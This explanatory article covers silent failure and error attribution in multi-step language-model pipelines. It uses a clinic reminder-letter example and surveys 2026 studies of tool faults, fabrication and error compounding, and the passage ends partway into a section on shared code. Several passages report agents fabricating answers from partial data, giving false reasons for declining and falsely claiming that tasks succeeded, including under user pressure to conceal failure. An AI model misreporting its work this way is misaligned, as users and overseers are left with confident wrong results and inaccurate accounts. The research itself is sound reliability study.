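# Silent failure and error attribution in multi-step language model pipelines

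## What a multi-step pipeline is and how it can fail without a signal

Many products built on language models chain several model calls together with database searches, calculations, messages and checks, so that later stages use what earlier stages produced. Such a chain is called a pipeline, and each recorded action in it, whether a model's output, a tool call or a check, is called a step. Companies and laboratories use pipelines to write software, query scientific databases and process loan applications.

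A pipeline fails silently when an early step produces false but well-formed output, every later step accepts it, and the user gets a confident wrong answer with no warning. Failure attribution means working out afterwards which step was responsible. Research on both draws on two older fields, dependable computing and the operation of large cloud services. Much of the research on these problems in language models dates from 2026.

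### The parts of a pipeline

The model call is the simplest part of a pipeline. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, describes a model on its own as answering one prompt and stopping, with no memory between calls. The model also cannot run anything, including tools, which are outside functions such as a database query or a mail program. It can only write out the name of a tool and the values to give it.

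Ordinary code around the model, called the harness, then carries out the call. Anthropic says of its own coding product, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, treats an agent as a model plus a harness. It lists six jobs for the harness: presenting observations to the model, managing its context (the text the model receives in a given call), running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and verifying results.

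The harness also handles memory. Because the model retains nothing, the harness stores earlier results and notes and puts some of them into the next prompt. A check tests what a step produced. It may be a few lines of code that confirm a date field contains a date, or a second model that reviews the first model's work.

In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the order of the steps in advance. An agent is a language model that chooses its next action based on the result of the last one. In *What makes a harness a harness*, De Macedo (2026) requires an agent harness to have this loop of reasoning, action and observation, so a fixed pipeline does not qualify. The distinction matters less for silent errors than one might expect, because both pass text from step to step. A pipeline in the broad sense may contain one agent, several or none.

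The Model Context Protocol is a published standard for connecting models to tools, and its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), sets out each message in the hand-over. A server lists its tools, each with a name and a schema, a formal description of the values the tool expects. The model picks one, say a weather tool, and supplies "New York" as the location. The harness sends the request. The server returns a result with some content (72°F, partly cloudy) and a flag, isError, which is true or false. The harness adds the content to the model's context, and the next model call begins.

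At that point the model has only the text of the result and cannot see its source directly. If the text is incomplete and nothing in it marks the gap, the model has very little evidence that anything is missing.

### A clinic's reminder letters

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 120 of whom are overdue for a blood test, and uses a five-step pipeline to find them and write to them. The database tool returns results in pages of 50 rows, and the caller has to request each additional page.

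| Step | What happens | Outward sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model writes a database query for overdue patients and does not ask for further pages | A valid query |
| 2 | The database tool returns 50 rows | Success status |
| 3 | A model writes "50 patients are overdue" | A clear sentence that matches the rows |
| 4 | A check looks at the format of the list and nothing else | Pass |
| 5 | A mail tool sends 50 letters | Success status |

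Seventy patients get no letter, even though every step ran to completion. The sentence in step 3 fairly describes the rows the model received, but it is false about the clinic.

Real services cut lists short in a similar way. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked public research APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another, for more records per page than the services allow. Six of the 14 APIs on which they could run this test returned fewer records than requested, with no error and with HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success. The clinic's query makes a different mistake, since it never requests the remaining records, but it also gets a short list with a success code.

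### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers to its user deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

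In the clinic, the failure is the 70 missing letters, and the error is a list of 50 patients that the pipeline treats as complete. The query in step 1 is the obvious candidate for the fault, but the fault could also be the tool's page limit or a check that looked only at format. Choosing among them takes judgement, since a fault is only the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. The answer depends partly on what each component was supposed to do. If the tool's documentation states the 50-row limit, the tool worked as specified.

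A fault can also be present in a system without producing an error, and Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. If only 40 of the clinic's patients had been overdue, the same query would have returned all of them, and the right letters would have gone out. A team that tried the pipeline on a small practice could have run it for months without triggering the fault.

Errors do not always become failures. A later step may overwrite the wrong value or never use it, or redundancy may stop it. For example, comparing the list with a separate count of overdue patients would have shown 120 patients but only 50 entries. Otherwise, the error spreads as Avižienis and colleagues describe for systems in general. If component A delivers a wrong result to component B, A has failed, and the result is an external fault for B. That fault produces a new error in B, and so on down the chain. The labels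 therefore depend on where one draws the system boundary. If the boundary surrounds the whole pipeline, a failure is a wrong result that reaches the user, and a bad list inside the pipeline is an error.

### Two meanings of "silent"

The same taxonomy separates failures by whether the user gets a warning. A failure is signaled if a mechanism detects the loss and raises a signal, and unsignaled otherwise. The detecting mechanism can itself fail, either by raising a false alarm or, as step 4 in the clinic did, by missing a real loss.

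In the current literature on language models, a silent failure is one in which a faulty result arrives with no signal that anything is wrong. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines it by three conditions: the tool call appears to succeed; the returned information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task; and nobody adequately discloses this to the user or agent downstream. In the paper's example, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent reports them as "the records."

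This definition applies to a single exchange between an agent and a tool. So does the one used by Dip and colleagues, who define a silent failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. The pipeline can still recover from a silent failure in one exchange if a later check catches the problem. The pipeline as a whole fails silently only if the wrong result reaches the user without a signal.

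Older reliability engineering uses "silent" in nearly the opposite way. Avižienis and colleagues define a silent failure as one in which a system delivers no service at all, as when a computer in a network stops sending messages. A fail-silent system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all of that kind. This is a virtue because a component that stops sending messages passes no wrong values to its neighbours, and they can detect that messages are missing. In the newer usage, a fail-silent design is defective because it carries on after a problem and gives no sign of it. A fail-loud design stops, withholds the result or raises an alarm when a check fails. The clinic's pipeline failed silently in the newer sense when it sent 50 letters. It would have failed silently in the older sense if it had shut down without sending any.

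### Why nothing raises an alarm

Conventional programs signal errors in several ways. A function that needs a number but receives a word stops with a type error. Division by zero raises an exception, a signal that halts the program unless other code catches it. Web services attach a status code to each reply. These signals work because programmers decided beforehand which values are valid, and a machine can test for invalid ones.

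The Model Context Protocol follows the same convention, with two kinds of error. A protocol error covers a defective request, such as one that names a tool that does not exist. A tool execution error comes back inside an ordinary result with isError set to true and a message describing the problem, for instance that a departure date must be in the future. The specification recommends that the harness show tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. Protocol errors may never reach the model. This works only if somebody has noticed the problem and set the flag. In the clinic example, isError would have been false because nobody had noticed the problem.

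A language model step has no comparable boundary between valid and invalid values, because it takes in and produces text, and a false sentence can be as well formed as a true one. Designers can require the output to follow a schema, so that a missing bracket or a word in place of a number causes a visible error, but a schema constrains only the output's form. The specification's weather example requires a numeric temperature, a description of conditions and a numeric humidity, and yesterday's readings from the wrong city would satisfy it. The clinic's fourth step is a schema check of this kind.

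In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write that a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can act on an early bad decision whose consequences appear many steps later. The delay can be long because runs that resolve issues in software projects often exceed 40 steps.

The contrast with ordinary software is real but easy to exaggerate, because ordinary software also returns wrong values without raising an error, and in the clinic the short list came from a database tool. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) sorts four tool faults by whether the agent receives an error message. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each produce one, and the paper calls these faults loud. A returned value with the right type but the wrong content is quiet. All four faults are in the tool layer, outside the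 model. Singh and colleagues likewise confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 scientific tools and traced 52 to the API and another 25 to the wrapper code that connects the API to the agent. They had picked tools with suspected problems, so the figures show where these failures occurred but not how common such failures are.

Adding a language model makes a pipeline more tolerant of unexpected input. A strict program that expects a list of rows but finds an error page will usually stop, whereas a model can treat the page as more text to work with. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an incident in which a model turned such a page into a fluent but false industry analysis.

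### Gray failure

Besides relying on error messages, operators of large systems run monitors, which typically record whether a service responds, how quickly, and with what status code. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the infrastructure that serves models, identifies a design mismatch in using these measurements for language model systems, because the measure of success does not depend on whether the task was done correctly. A monitor on the clinic's pipeline would show five completed steps whether or not the result was correct.

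Cloud engineers met a version of this problem earlier. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), which draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure service, describes systems in which an internal observer monitors the system's health and a reactor starts repairs when the observer reports trouble. Gray failure occurs when at least one application using the system detects a problem but the observer does not. For example, the part of a server that handles requests can hang while a separate part keeps sending a regular "heartbeat" signal. If the observer relies on the heartbeat, no repair starts and customers get no service. In one kind of Azure incident, virtual machines lost their outside network connections, but their heartbeats travelled by a local route that did not use that network, so recovery did not start until a user complained.

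The clinic's case is worse in one respect, because at first nobody detects a problem. Huang and colleagues classify cases by whether the application and the observer each find a problem, and when neither does, they count no gray failure and at most a minor latent fault. On the day the letters go out, the monitor shows success, the staff see a plausible number, and a patient who was due a letter has no reason to notice that it didn't come. The service has already failed under the 2004 definition, because it deviates from correct service whether or not anyone has noticed. It becomes a gray failure only later, perhaps when a doctor comes across a patient whose test is months overdue.

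By then the clinic is also likely to face a problem seen in Azure, which Huang and colleagues call the blame game. A storage or network problem could crash a virtual machine by cutting it off from its disk, and the computing cluster's detector might then attribute the crash to the computing side. Teams blamed one another because none had clear evidence of the true cause. The clinic's staff could similarly argue over whether the fault lay with the person who wrote the query prompt, the one who set the page limit or the one who decided that a format check was enough.

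How do errors like this one arise, and what happens to them as they pass from step to step? Can designers make them visible before the letters go out? Once somebody notices that 70 letters are missing, can a person or a model find the step that caused the error?

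## How a bad tool result becomes a confident answer

In the clinic, before the letters went out, the database tool returned part of a list with a success status, and the model then described it as the complete list. Researchers have studied the first problem by sending flawed requests to real services, and the second by giving models bad results on purpose and checking what they told the user.

### Requests that the tool did not carry out

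In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) called a commercial people-search service four times to find vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. They varied only how they wrote the job level and the company size. Every call returned HTTP 200 and no error.

| Job level | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
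| vp | left out | 160,884 |

Only the first call got an answer to the question, because it used the service's own term, "vp", and wrote the company-size range with a comma. The service did not recognise "vice_president" and returned nothing, which looks as though no such people existed. When the range had a hyphen, the service ignored company size altogether and returned exactly the same count as the fourth call, which left the size out. Li and colleagues call the ignored condition a silent drop and consider it more dangerous than the empty result. A careful reader might question a zero, but 160,884 records look normal, even though most of them belong to companies of the wrong size.

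Suppose the clinic's database marks patients as "past due" and the model searches for "overdue". The clinic would write to nobody if the tool returned an empty list, or to all 1,000 patients if the tool dropped the condition.

To find out when services behave like this, Li and colleagues compared three calls for each of many parameters, the fields that a caller fills in: one without the parameter, one with a valid value and one with an altered value. If the altered call gave the same result as the call without the parameter, the service had dropped the condition. The alterations imitated what a language model might write, such as a synonym, a different separator or a misspelled field name. The researchers scored 219 altered calls on 71 parameters from 27 vendors.

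Whether an invalid call failed silently depended on where the publisher stated the rule for valid values. Some publishers put it in the schema, for instance as a list of permitted terms, where software can check it, while others mentioned it only in the description. Excluding calls that services interpreted correctly anyway, all 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable rule returned an accurate error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently.

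That contrast is less surprising because the researchers reached the vendors through Monid, a company that offers many services through a single interface. Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor, and a validator can reject only what the schema forbids. The experiment shows what a schema and a validator catch together, but gives little evidence about whether vendors with tidy schemas handle bad requests better on their own.

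The sample is limited to read-only services on Monid that cost at most two cents a call and for which the researchers could construct a valid request, so 44 of 61 should not be taken as the failure rate of production APIs. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. The count could also understate failures, because they excluded 42 parameters that had no visible effect on the results, and services may have been ignoring some of those.

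Li and colleagues examined 2,501 public API descriptions without making any calls. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any rule that software could check, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule in prose but not in the schema. These gaps leave room for silent failure, but the figures don't measure how often it happens.

Two other studies suggest that silent faults do occur in ordinary services. Dip and colleagues found at least one in 11 of 15 public research APIs. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) examines 53,078 recorded responses from 427 tools. All the responses were marked successful and none had an injected fault, but some contained an error message and others lacked the expected data. For example, a cryptocurrency price tool returned an empty object.

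### How models run into these gaps

A flawed request matters only if a model is likely to make it. Li and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary tasks on live services. The description of one parameter, for a person's department, gave "executive" as an example but omitted the other 17 or so terms the service accepted. On tasks that needed one of the unlisted terms, all 88 attempts failed silently. On two parameters whose descriptions listed every accepted term, 9 of 178 attempts did. When the researchers moved the department list into the schema, failures on that parameter fell to 0 of 89, which shows that the models could choose the right term when they were given the options.

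A different loss occurred with a car-listing service whose description read "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested "used" in all 23 attempts and got back 21 plausible rows. The service returned what the call requested, but the models had dropped the user's condition before making the call. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade and acknowledge that their method cannot detect it, because comparing calls does not reveal what the user wanted.

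### Losses between the database and the model

The wrapper between an API and an agent can also lose information. Singh and colleagues audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents, and traced most of the 91 silent failures they found to APIs and wrappers. A model first compared each database's website, documentation, API and wrapper and proposed places where they disagreed. An agent then ran queries aimed at those places. Two of the authors checked 198 test cases by hand and confirmed the 91 failures.

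The losses in the confirmed cases are ordinary. A wrapper for EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy data with more than 61,000 entries, returns at most 1,000 rows. The wrapper for BV-BRC, a database of bacterial and viral genomes, omits the database's completeness and contamination scores for each genome, so an agent cannot tell a good genome from a poor one. The ClinicalTrials.gov website explicitly marks trials that have posted no results, but the wrapper returns a success status and an empty field.

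In a few cases, the agent received what it needed but misread it. For example, ChIP-Atlas, a database on how proteins bind to DNA, reports a score that measures statistical significance on a logarithmic scale, and the agent mistook it for a general confidence score.

Singh and colleagues use the term silent amplification for the error an agent adds to a loss that began earlier in the pipeline. A cap of 1,000 rows is a minor limitation that a programmer can work around, but if the agent presents the returned rows as all the matching records, it makes a false statement about the database. The audit attributes such cases to the place where the loss began, which partly explains its low count of agent errors. The queries also targeted known gaps and deliberately did not ask the agent to check whether its results were complete. Singh and colleagues warn against concluding that agents seldom go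 wrong.

### Early evidence of misplaced trust

The second stage begins when the bad result reaches the model. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) studied this stage by giving five models of the time simple arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a broken calculator's result that had the wrong digit, magnitude or sign. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than with no calculator.

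When Sun and colleagues warned GPT-3.5 that the tool could give incorrect answers and asked it to verify the output, its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning rose from 46% to 81%.

More recent work with agents has not repeated that success. Kraishan put faults into multi-step tasks such as booking travel and managing files, and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message and in 58.8% of trials in which the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The 58.8% figure overstates how well agents detected wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Adding a prompt instruction to check each result made no difference to detection.

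The gap probably exists because a model can check a calculator's result by doing the sum itself, but can't check most other tools this way. If a tool reports how many of a clinic's patients are overdue, the model has nothing to compare the number with, so it can't follow an instruction to verify it.

### Partial data and refusals

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on this stage. Its test environment, RetryRealistic, gives an agent eight tools that work on a real file system with real permissions, a real database, a local web server and a restricted command line. A layer of code between the agent and its tools injects most of the faults, and the operating system or the web server produces the rest. Three of the nine kinds of fault (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) are temporary, and a retry succeeds half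 the time. The other six persist however often the agent repeats the call.

The researchers wrote 30 tasks that need between two and seven tool calls. Each task has a known correct answer and a second way to reach it that avoids the fault. They tested four agents, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each agent ran every compatible combination of task and fault three times, for 2,100 faulted runs in total. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the correct one. It graded a run as correct, as an honest failure if the agent reported that it had no result, or as a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

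A fabrication in this sense can result from a genuine calculation on incomplete data. In one case, a file read returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

Depending on the model, the agents answered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and fabricated an answer in 6% to 26%. DeepSeek-V4 did best on both measures, and the smallest Llama model did worst. But more accurate models did not always fabricate less. Claude Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% against 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19.0% against 5.5%). About half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with about a third for the smallest Llama, which failed far more often.

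The kind of fault made a large difference, as the pooled results of Kaynar and colleagues show.

| Fault | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3 | 22.2 | 39.5 |
| Malformed output | 16.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 |
| Permission denied | 15.3 | 78.1 | 6.6 |
| Timeout | 14.7 | 25.3 | 60.0 |
| Network error | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.3 |
| Login required | 13.2 | 53.4 | 33.3 |
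| Program exits with an error | 11.1 | 33.3 | 55.6 |
| Not found | 11.1 | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Database locked | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

Partial data, the clinic's problem, led to fabrication more than twice as often as any other fault. The figure of 38.3% may be too low, because it includes runs in which the fault changed nothing. This happened in 84 of the 307 runs in which the fault fired, for example when the tool returned a single row that the injector could not shorten.

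Agents rarely recovered from a permission denial, partly because the environment stopped them from changing the file's permissions. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek's share of correct answers under this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while the smallest Llama's barely changed. The 78.1% of honest failures therefore describes agents that mostly had no answer to give, though they could have invented one and usually did not.

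### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues argue that fabrication usually happens through what they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time it sees it, does not retry the call or flag a problem, and builds its answer on that data. In their account, fabrication less often comes after an agent has retried a call many times and is running short of steps.

In one study's tests with persistent faults, 20.7% of runs ended in fabrication when the agent retried a visibly failing call at most once. When it retried three or more times, 7.0% ended in fabrication and 82.2% in an honest failure.

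These results don't establish that retrying prevents fabrication. The tool returns a truncated list as a success, so the call never counts as a visible failure. Because of how failures are counted, runs with truncated lists, the data that most tempts an agent to fabricate, tend to fall in the low-retry group whatever the agent does. When access was denied outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried, which also suggests that retrying itself has little effect. Only 10.9% of the runs with three or more retries produced correct answers, compared with 45.1% of those with one or none.

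Kaynar and colleagues recognise the problem with the count and add a second one, which measures how often agents repeated the faulted call in runs with partial or malformed data. In 554 of 609 such runs, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This fits the idea that agents do not notice the fault. The remaining 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call more often would have helped.

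Their best evidence comes from an experiment that varied only the content of the tool's response. The fault occurred in the same call in the same task, but the tool returned either misleading partial data, a valid but empty result, or a statement that the data was unavailable. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result, and 16.0% when told the data was unavailable. For DeepSeek, the contrast was 25% against zero. For the smallest Llama, it was only 37% against 33%, so that model fabricated almost as often without any data.

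Reasoning before acting gave some protection against fabrication. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Instructing the agents never to fabricate reduced the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, mainly on faults with an explicit error. It did not help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that has not noticed a gap has no reason to think the instruction applies. A second model that monitored the agents reduced fabrication further, though least on partial data.

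### Whether the response declares the failure

In RetryRealistic, an agent can look for the answer another way. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* to isolate what a model writes when it has nothing to report. They wrote 1,024 requests for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as an account balance or a flight's status. The model had to call the tool, and the tool always returned something unusable. In two of the eight failure types, the response had an error status. In the other six, the status was "ok", but the response contained, for example, a redacted value, unreadable characters or an outdated figure.

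Sethi and colleagues count a response as dishonest if it states a value that the data does not support, or if it declines and gives a false reason, such as a policy that does not exist. The label describes only the text, not any intent behind it. Their main analysis covers 688 requests for information that the tool claimed to provide. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a dishonest response to 14.10% of them when given an ordinary business prompt.

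All of those responses followed undeclared failures; the rate was 0.0% when the status was "error". When the status was "ok", the rate was 3.5% for truncated responses, 23.3% for corrupted values and 45.3% for redacted ones. Some of the counted answers would do limited harm because they only repeat the unusable content, and a user who reads that the balance is "#Zx!!" will know that something is wrong.

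Truncation was the least harmful of the undeclared failures here, yet partial data was the most harmful fault in RetryRealistic. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so the answer was obviously missing, while Kaynar and colleagues left enough rows to compute an answer. The harm seems to depend on whether the response contains something that can stand in for the answer, as the clinic's 50 rows did.

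Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% by changing the prompt. The new prompt required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and listed the situations that count as failure. On the same 688 requests, 92 responses improved and one got worse. Asking the model to verify the data, without giving it a failure status to report, cut the rate only to 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the original prompt left the model no approved alternative to answering. The standard prompts they examined from nine agent frameworks all lacked instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

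The gain was smaller in those real prompts. Dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. Every request in the benchmark ends in a failed retrieval, so the results cannot show how often the status line would lead a model to reject good data. The status line also helps only if the model can see from the response that something is missing, so in the clinic case the model would very likely have written "OK".

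Models sometimes claim success even when the tool reports its failure. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models an explicit tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test program, and asked for a reply to the user. With no special instructions, 22.8% of replies falsely claimed that the task or a check had succeeded. Sethi and colleagues found a rate of 0.0%, but the false claims in this study came mostly from requests that put pressure on the model. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and it was also high when the user asked the model to conceal the failure. It was close to zero when the request was neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer. Each kind of request used different tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the wording. Still, it suggests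 that an error message protects the user mainly when the request allows the model to answer "I don't know".

Zhu and colleagues also found that requiring the reply to have separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced false claims of success to 0.8%.

### Bad values in longer tasks

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the difference between declared and undeclared failures persists in longer tasks, where an agent has to plan. Its 327 retail tasks draw on 1,665 tools, need at least five tool calls and take about 25 turns on average. The agent has to search for suitable tools as it goes. The researchers replaced some of the useful tools with ones that returned an explicit error, silently returned a useless value, or did a related but different job, but they always left at least one working route.

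Silent failures produced the lowest accuracy in all four models compared when the number of blocked routes was held constant. Some of the bad values were obvious, such as a refund status that came back as "tuna". Liu and colleagues also found that 11.99% of call attempts under silent failures reused a value from an unreliable tool, compared with 9.67% under explicit failures. The difference is modest, and agents tried to reuse bad values even when errors were explicit.

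### What the user is told

Even after a wrong tool result, a pipeline can still give the user a suitably cautious answer at the last step. Li and colleagues examined this step in 94 runs where a live service had returned zero rows. The model told the user that nothing existed in 41% of the runs, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In another 12% it invented a figure. One model, asked how many engineers work at American companies, answered 5 to 7 million, a number the service had not supplied. In 11 of the 94 runs the model tried another search term before answering, but none of these attempts found the missing records. One model removed the search condition altogether and received 42.6 million unfiltered rows, creating a silent drop of its own.

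More than half of the responses contained some hedge, so the agents did not blindly pass on every false zero. But a user who gets a hedged answer still has to find out what happened, with less information than the agent had.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, started with runs that had failed for any reason and measured how many ended with a claim of success. The first set of runs came from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service in which a program checks the final state of the database. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Among failed runs, the share with such a claim was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail, but 3% for telecom. Across models, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

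These are shares of failures, and most runs succeeded. The 616 false claims make up about 6% of all 9,876 runs. Advani identified them by searching each run's closing message for phrases such as "has been processed". This method agreed with human labels in 91.5% of 200 cases but left a fifth of the failures unclassified.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer in those tasks can also check and change the state of the device, and so might notice a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer can do this, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

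The second set came from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, where the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so the measure doesn't depend on how the agent phrases its answer. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". Advani left out agent designs that always record success and runs that recorded nothing, and the models are older ones such as GPT-4o, so the figure does not carry over to current agents in general. Many of these agents only read data and never changed anything. Such a run can fail even when every tool worked correctly, so false success is a broader problem than accepting a bad tool result.

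### Is the fault or the model to blame?

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the choice of model. Part of their evidence is that fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, while the choice of model explains 3.8%.

Both shares are small, adding up to about a tenth of the variation. The rest comes from the particular task, combinations of task, fault and model, and chance. Small shares are normal when each run has a yes-or-no outcome, and rates can still differ widely. When a run involves partial data, the estimated risk of fabrication rises to 38%, but the agent is still more likely not to fabricate.

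The ratio also depends heavily on which faults and models the researchers chose. One fault, partial data, accounts for much of the effect. Fabrication rates ranged from 6.1% to 16.4% across the other eight faults, and from 5.5% to 25.9% across the four models. A different selection could have reversed the order. The experiment that varied only the content of the response is more persuasive, because that change alone roughly doubled the rate.

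Other results show that the choice of model matters too, but they don't make it easy to pick a safe one. The range from 13% to 79% in Advani's customer-service data is far wider than anything in RetryRealistic. Zhu and colleagues found the lowest rate of false success, 6.0%, in the small Llama 3.1 8B and the highest, 34.0%, in Claude Sonnet 5. The evidence on extra reasoning is mixed. Removing it increased fabrication in RetryRealistic, but Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to use its reasoning to explain why the action must have worked.

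A model reading a tool's response can notice an error only if the response contains some sign of it, which is why all the models that attempted the department task failed until the schema included the list of terms. When the response does contain a clue, some models notice it more often than others. The clinic's list contains one because 50 is a round number and a common page size, so a model might have asked for a second page. If the tool had instead lost 13 patients from the middle of the list, the remaining 107 would have looked ordinary.

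## How errors travel, grow or die out across steps

After silent ingestion puts a wrong value into a run, the value still has to pass through the remaining steps before it reaches the user. These steps may repeat it, build new errors on it or happen to correct it. Simple arithmetic shows how fast small error rates add up over a long run, and experiments on models, shared code and teams of agents show where that arithmetic is inaccurate.

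### The arithmetic of compounding

If each step independently has probability e of making an error, and any error spoils the result, a run of n steps produces a correct result with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 2% per step, a 50-step run produces a correct result about 36% of the time.

If a check after each step catches a share d of the errors and repairs them immediately, the effective error rate falls to e(1 − d) and the chance of a correct run rises to (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ. With d = 0.8, the effective rate is 0.4% and about 82% of runs are correct, the same as with an unchecked model that makes a fifth as many errors.

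Improving detection also helps more when most errors are already being caught. Raising the share of errors caught from zero to 10% adds about 4 percentage points to the success rate, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds almost 9.

If the check can only stop the run and cannot repair anything, the share of correct results stays at 36%. The share of runs that finish without an alarm is (1 − ed)ⁿ, or about 45%, and the other 55% stop. Subtracting the correct runs from those that finish leaves 8% that deliver a wrong result with no signal, compared with 64% when there is no check.

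The value of d depends on the kind of error. The clinic's format check might catch every malformed date, but it could never catch a missing patient, so d was zero for the error that mattered. A catch rate averaged over all errors can look good only because most of them are easy to catch.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to estimate how long a run can get before its chance of success drops below some level s. That length is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy of a single step. The chance of success falls below one half at step 35 if accuracy is 98%, and at step 173 if the check from the example raises effective accuracy to 99.6%. Sinha and colleagues present the formula as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves.

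### Models that err more after erring

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts.

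A constant error rate could produce that decline by compounding, so the researchers also scored each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell, so the error rate rose in later turns.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the conversation history with artificial ones containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so length did some harm. It fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free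 history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is that developers train language models largely to predict a likely continuation of a text. After many wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their training rewards correct answers, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring back to earlier answers. For non-reasoning models, deleting the earlier history helped, but telling them to verify their answers did not fully solve the problem.

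This is good news for pipelines built on current reasoning models, but the scoring method limits what it shows. A model that adds the right number to a wrong total is scored as correct for that turn, even though the total is still wrong. In the clinic, a model unaffected by self-conditioning would still have drafted 50 flawless letters from an incomplete list.

### Errors that stay in shared work

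Errors can also persist outside the conversation, in files or databases that later steps use. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) studies this in software maintenance, where each bug fix changes the code that the next one builds on. It groups 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, most of them three bugs long, and tests seven models.

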